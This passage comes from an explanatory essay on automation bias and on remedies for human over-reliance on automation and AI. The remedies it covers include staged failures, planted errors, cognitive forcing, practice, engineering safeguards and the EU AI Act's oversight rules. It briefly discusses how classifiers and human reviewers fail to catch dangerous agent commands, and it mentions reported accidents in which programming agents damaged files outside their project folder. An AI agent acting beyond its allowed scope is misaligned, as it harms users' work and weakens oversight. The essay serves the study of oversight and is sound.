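The warned students learned about as much from one real failure as the others had learned from the training. Staging a failure lets people learn this before a mistake does any harm.

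Students who had seen missed alarms in training looked at the readings more often while all seemed well, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students. In an earlier experiment, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses but not watch for missing alarms. A trainer would therefore have to stage a failure of every function. That is feasible for an aid with two functions, but an AI agent can fail in ways that nobody has listed. The students also took the test straight after training, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

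The clean-record formula gives a rough idea of how the effect of staged failures might fade. With a uniform prior, someone who has seen k failures in n trials should expect a failure rate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). The employee who approves payments stops checking when this rate falls to 0.5%, which takes 198 payments without an error. If two of her first ten payments were wrong, it takes 598 payments in total, provided the rest are correct. Two staged failures would therefore about triple the time she keeps checking, but she would still stop eventually. If she knows that the trainer staged them, she has no reason to count them, though the experience may still change her habits.

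A confidence display is meant to help users adjust their trust case by case. Suppose a program is right 90% of the time and marks a fifth of its outputs as doubtful. If 54% of the doubtful outputs and 99% of the others are right, a user who checks only the doubtful ones will look at 92% of the errors. If the marks were random, she would look at only 20% of the errors. The display is therefore only as useful as its ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones. It also makes confident errors harder to catch, because people tend to put in less effort when an AI seems sure. Users also have to notice the display, and the Royal Majesty's officers did not.

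### Keeping people's attention

A car can monitor its driver by sensing hands on the wheel or by tracking the driver's eyes with a camera. Tesla's December 2023 update went beyond alerts by suspending automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention. Kahn and colleagues point out that the update came with an optional written summary and no training.

Such monitoring could save time at the first step of a takeover. In 59 of the Autopilot crashes that US regulators examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. An alert that brought the driver's eyes back to the road two seconds after the hazard appeared would have left at least three seconds to take over, which is about the average takeover time in experiments. But sensors track only a driver's hands or eyes, and a driver can hold the wheel while watching a film or look at the road while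 thinking about something else.

Breaks and rotation follow from Bainbridge's point that people cannot watch an uneventful source for much more than half an hour. European aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes of other work. But rotation can only bring attention back to the level of a fresh person, which may still be poor. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Someone who has just arrived also has to work out what is going on, which the captain of Air France 447 failed to do when he returned to the cockpit.

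Airports also plant errors. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag, and the screener gets feedback on whether they spotted it. At many airports in the EU, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

The images have to look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their own airport. About a third contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to bags. Screeners at that airport found 88% of the planted threats, but they may have recognised some as fakes,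 so they might find fewer real ones.

Planted targets can also help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for rare letters among similar shapes. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, planting extra targets raised the share of real ones they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. The students looked sooner at shapes that resembled the targets planted most often, but they did not look at more shapes. In another experiment, with two kinds of target, planting only one kind did not help people find the other. Planted errors, like staged failures, therefore prepare people only for the errors that somebody thought of. Even so, Becker and colleagues list several simpler remedies that had failed to eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets, including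 a forced delay before answering and a live display of the areas a person had not yet searched.

Planted errors can also change a person's incentives, which better knowledge of the system cannot do. The employee stops checking payments sooner than she should because she bears only a small part of each loss. If her employer plants errors in 1% of payments and takes $2,000 from her bonus for each one she misses, a check is worth at least 0.01 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $10 to her, twice what it costs. This remains true however good the program becomes, as long as she cannot tell the planted errors from the real ones.

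### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing became a popular remedy for over-reliance on AI after Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI recommended both the ingredient and the replacement, and was right 75% of the time. Some designs showed its advice at once, with an explanation. The forcing designs made people wait for the advice, ask for it or give their own answer before seeing it.

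| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people without any AI did much better on those questions. Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. With forcing, people seem to have caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct answers, which is worthwhile only where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

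The benefit was also uneven. Forcing helped everyone spot the ingredient the AI had missed. But only people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, did significantly better on the complete answer, which included the replacement.

Later results are mixed. The trainee teachers who judged a problem first were better at resisting an AI's errors, but answering first did not help the listeners in Marburg. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

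An agent's plan is harder to judge in advance than a single answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. One group first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the "what if" group accepted the most. Only that difference was statistically significant. Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

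Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduce over-reliance, but people who got these questions did not clearly do better than people who got none. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of being accurate than the group without questions. That analysis also reversed which tasks were harder, making the faulty drafts look easier to judge than the sound ones. The outcome may therefore be coded backwards, in which case the questions did help.

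Doctors may prefer a reminder to a compulsory exercise. Qazi and colleagues tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. In three cases, the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues beside each recommendation. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other was a traffic light based on three AI models' average confidence that the recommendation was right. According to the trial's registered protocol, red meant that this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was above that accuracy but below 100%, and green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

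Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on those. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues. It also cannot show whether physicians thought harder when they saw a red light or just believed it. The light's three judges included a model from the same family as the one that wrote the advice.

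Jovchevski and colleagues want designers to add friction more deliberately. They propose *reflection machines*, which question users about their decisions, and *defeaters*, which give users reasons to doubt an output. A heart-sound system could prompt a physician to say what she heard before she accepts a result of "normal", or warn her that the picture and the sound do not match. The warning seems more promising for someone who has already listened and still defers to the machine, because it gives her new evidence, but the system must be able to detect such mismatches.

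### Practising without the machine

The usual proposal for keeping up people's skills is regular practice without the automation. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed six months later. The airline preferred its pilots to use as much automation as possible.

The evidence that people need practice is stronger than the evidence for any particular practice schedule. The doctors in Poland did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so if AI caused the decline there, that much practice did not prevent it. Practice in ordinary conditions may also fail to build the skills people need when they have to intervene. The copilots of Air France 447 needed to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable instruments, and an airline can rehearse that safely only in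 a simulator.

Practice on real cases can lead to more errors. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and a doctor 85%. If she handles one case in 20 alone, her patients suffer five more errors in every 1,000 cases than if she always followed the AI. She could avoid most of these by making her own diagnosis first and then looking at the AI's. Cognitive forcing uses the same procedure to reduce over-reliance, but it may be worth using for the practice even where it does not have that effect.

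### Two missile systems

Employers decide how much practice people get, what they learn to expect from a machine and who takes the blame. Kahn and colleagues examine the effect of such decisions by comparing two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles with radar and can identify and fire at a threat without a human decision.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
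|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | The Navy preferred human decisions |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills | A manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe could be faulty |
| Accident | In 2003, Patriot units mistook coalition aircraft for threats, and three people died | In 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people |

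In some of the Patriot incidents, a person had to confirm the target and confirmed a wrong one. Jovchevski and colleagues report that operators complied even though they had seen that some displays were wrong. On the Vincennes, by contrast, Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

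The Army's crews relied too much on their system and the Navy's crew too little, as their doctrines would lead us to expect. But if each accident had been equally likely to involve either error, both would have matched the doctrine by chance one time in four. The cases also took place 15 years apart, on land and at sea, and the Army had a reason for its default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. The comparison does show that disasters can happen under either doctrine even with a person in charge. To learn which doctrine is safer, we would need to know how often each led crews to the right decision.

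A larger study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared future officers with civilians. It asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Cadets learn about AI and about decisions in combat, which may explain the difference. But the academy also selects its students, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say they cannot prove that training was the cause.

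### Designs that need less vigilance

All of these remedies still need a person to catch the error. Engineers can also reduce the harm that an uncaught error does.

*Automated checks* compare an output with a rule or a second source. For example, a payment program could hold any payment to an account that does not match the supplier's records. In *safe stopping*, a system that detects a problem puts itself into a harmless state instead of waiting for help. A payment program can simply stop, but a car has to find a place to stop, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. A system that stops readily will also stop for false alarms, which is why Uber delayed its test car's braking.

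*Reversible actions* give people time to discover a mistake. A program can copy every file before an agent changes it, or a bank can hold a large payment for a day. If users can undo 90% of harmful actions, permanent losses fall by up to 90% without anyone paying closer attention. But some harms can't be undone, such as a thief reading a password, and a copy that the program deletes after a week doesn't help someone who notices the damage after two weeks.

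*Limits* make some actions impossible. An operating system that let a programming agent write only to the project's folder could have prevented many of the reported accidents that damaged files outside it. It would not have protected the work inside the folder, and users can switch off limits that get in their way.

Aircraft makers disagree about whether pilots should be able to override the aircraft's limits. Airbus uses *hard* limits, which stop pilots from making manoeuvres that could damage the aircraft or make them lose control of it. Boeing prefers *soft* limits, which warn pilots but let them go ahead. Kahn and colleagues note that both makers have good safety records and think either approach can work if the maker applies it consistently and explains it to pilots.

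Each has also failed. On Air France 447, the hard limits that guard against a stall disappeared when the pilots needed them. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max to help prevent stalls but did not explain it adequately to pilots. Acting on readings from a single sensor, MCAS pushed down the noses of two aircraft that were not stalling. Both crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

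### Whether the trust just moves to another machine

People can over-trust a safeguard as they can other automation, so they need to know how reliable it is. MCAS was a safeguard, and so are the classifier that approves an agent's commands and the traffic light beside ChatGPT's advice. A user who believes her backup program can restore any file has good reason to stop checking what her agent deletes, because she expects the loss from an error, L, to be small. But if the program stopped making copies a month ago, she is relying on a safeguard that no longer works, as the Royal Majesty's officers relied on a GPS that had lost its signal.

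Shifting trust from an agent to a safeguard can still be worthwhile. A rule that confines an agent to one folder is much simpler than the agent, so engineers can test it thoroughly. A classifier that flags dangerous commands is harder to test, because nobody can list all the commands it will receive.

A safeguard is also less useful if it fails at the same time as the system. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty was useless for this reason. Suppose two automated checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they miss them independently, only 1% get past both. If half of what each one misses would get past any check of that kind, more than 5% get past both. Adding Anthropic's human testers to its classifier would have cut the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%, even though a human reviewer might be expected to make very different mistakes from a classifier.

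AI models that use other programs to check their work may also trust those programs too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether a language model that looks for security flaws in code relies too heavily on its scanning tool when the tool reports no flaws. It tests the remedies that researchers have tried on people, including making the model commit to an answer before it sees the tool's result.

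### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some of these remedies for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess borrowers or grade students.

Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that *deployers*, the organisations that use it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight arrangements. This transparency is far less than full visibility, since the provider does not have to show anyone the model's internal states.

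Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee effectively. As far as appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

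None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

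Vicente and Matute (2026) point out in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that current laws depend heavily on human oversight but do not define adequate oversight. A company could give its staff a stop button and a paragraph about automation bias, and it would be hard to say whether that was adequate.

### Whether knowing about the bias reduces it

Most of the evidence suggests that awareness helps a little. A warning alone did not stop most of the students Bahner and colleagues tested from overlooking the first fault the automation missed, and wrong advice still influenced physicians in Qazi's first trial after they had taken a course on language models.

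Vicente and Matute found a more encouraging result in three experiments with 616 people. Participants classified 60 pictures of invented tissue samples with help from an AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, then classified 25 alone. In the first experiment, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when they had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when they had read the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time. In the second, a general warning about AI errors and biases made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistake once they were working alone.

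The third experiment added a group that never had the AI. People who used the AI after a warning still made more errors than this group, so the warning removed only part of the harm. Participants also read the warning just before they started, whereas an employee may have read one a year ago.

These warnings were about the AI's errors, while Article 14 is about the user's tendency to defer, which is harder to notice. In the traffic map experiment, people's self-reported trust did not predict how much wrong advice they followed. A supervisor can understand automation bias and still sincerely believe she is not showing it at the moment. Her employer could check by planting a few errors and counting how many she catches.
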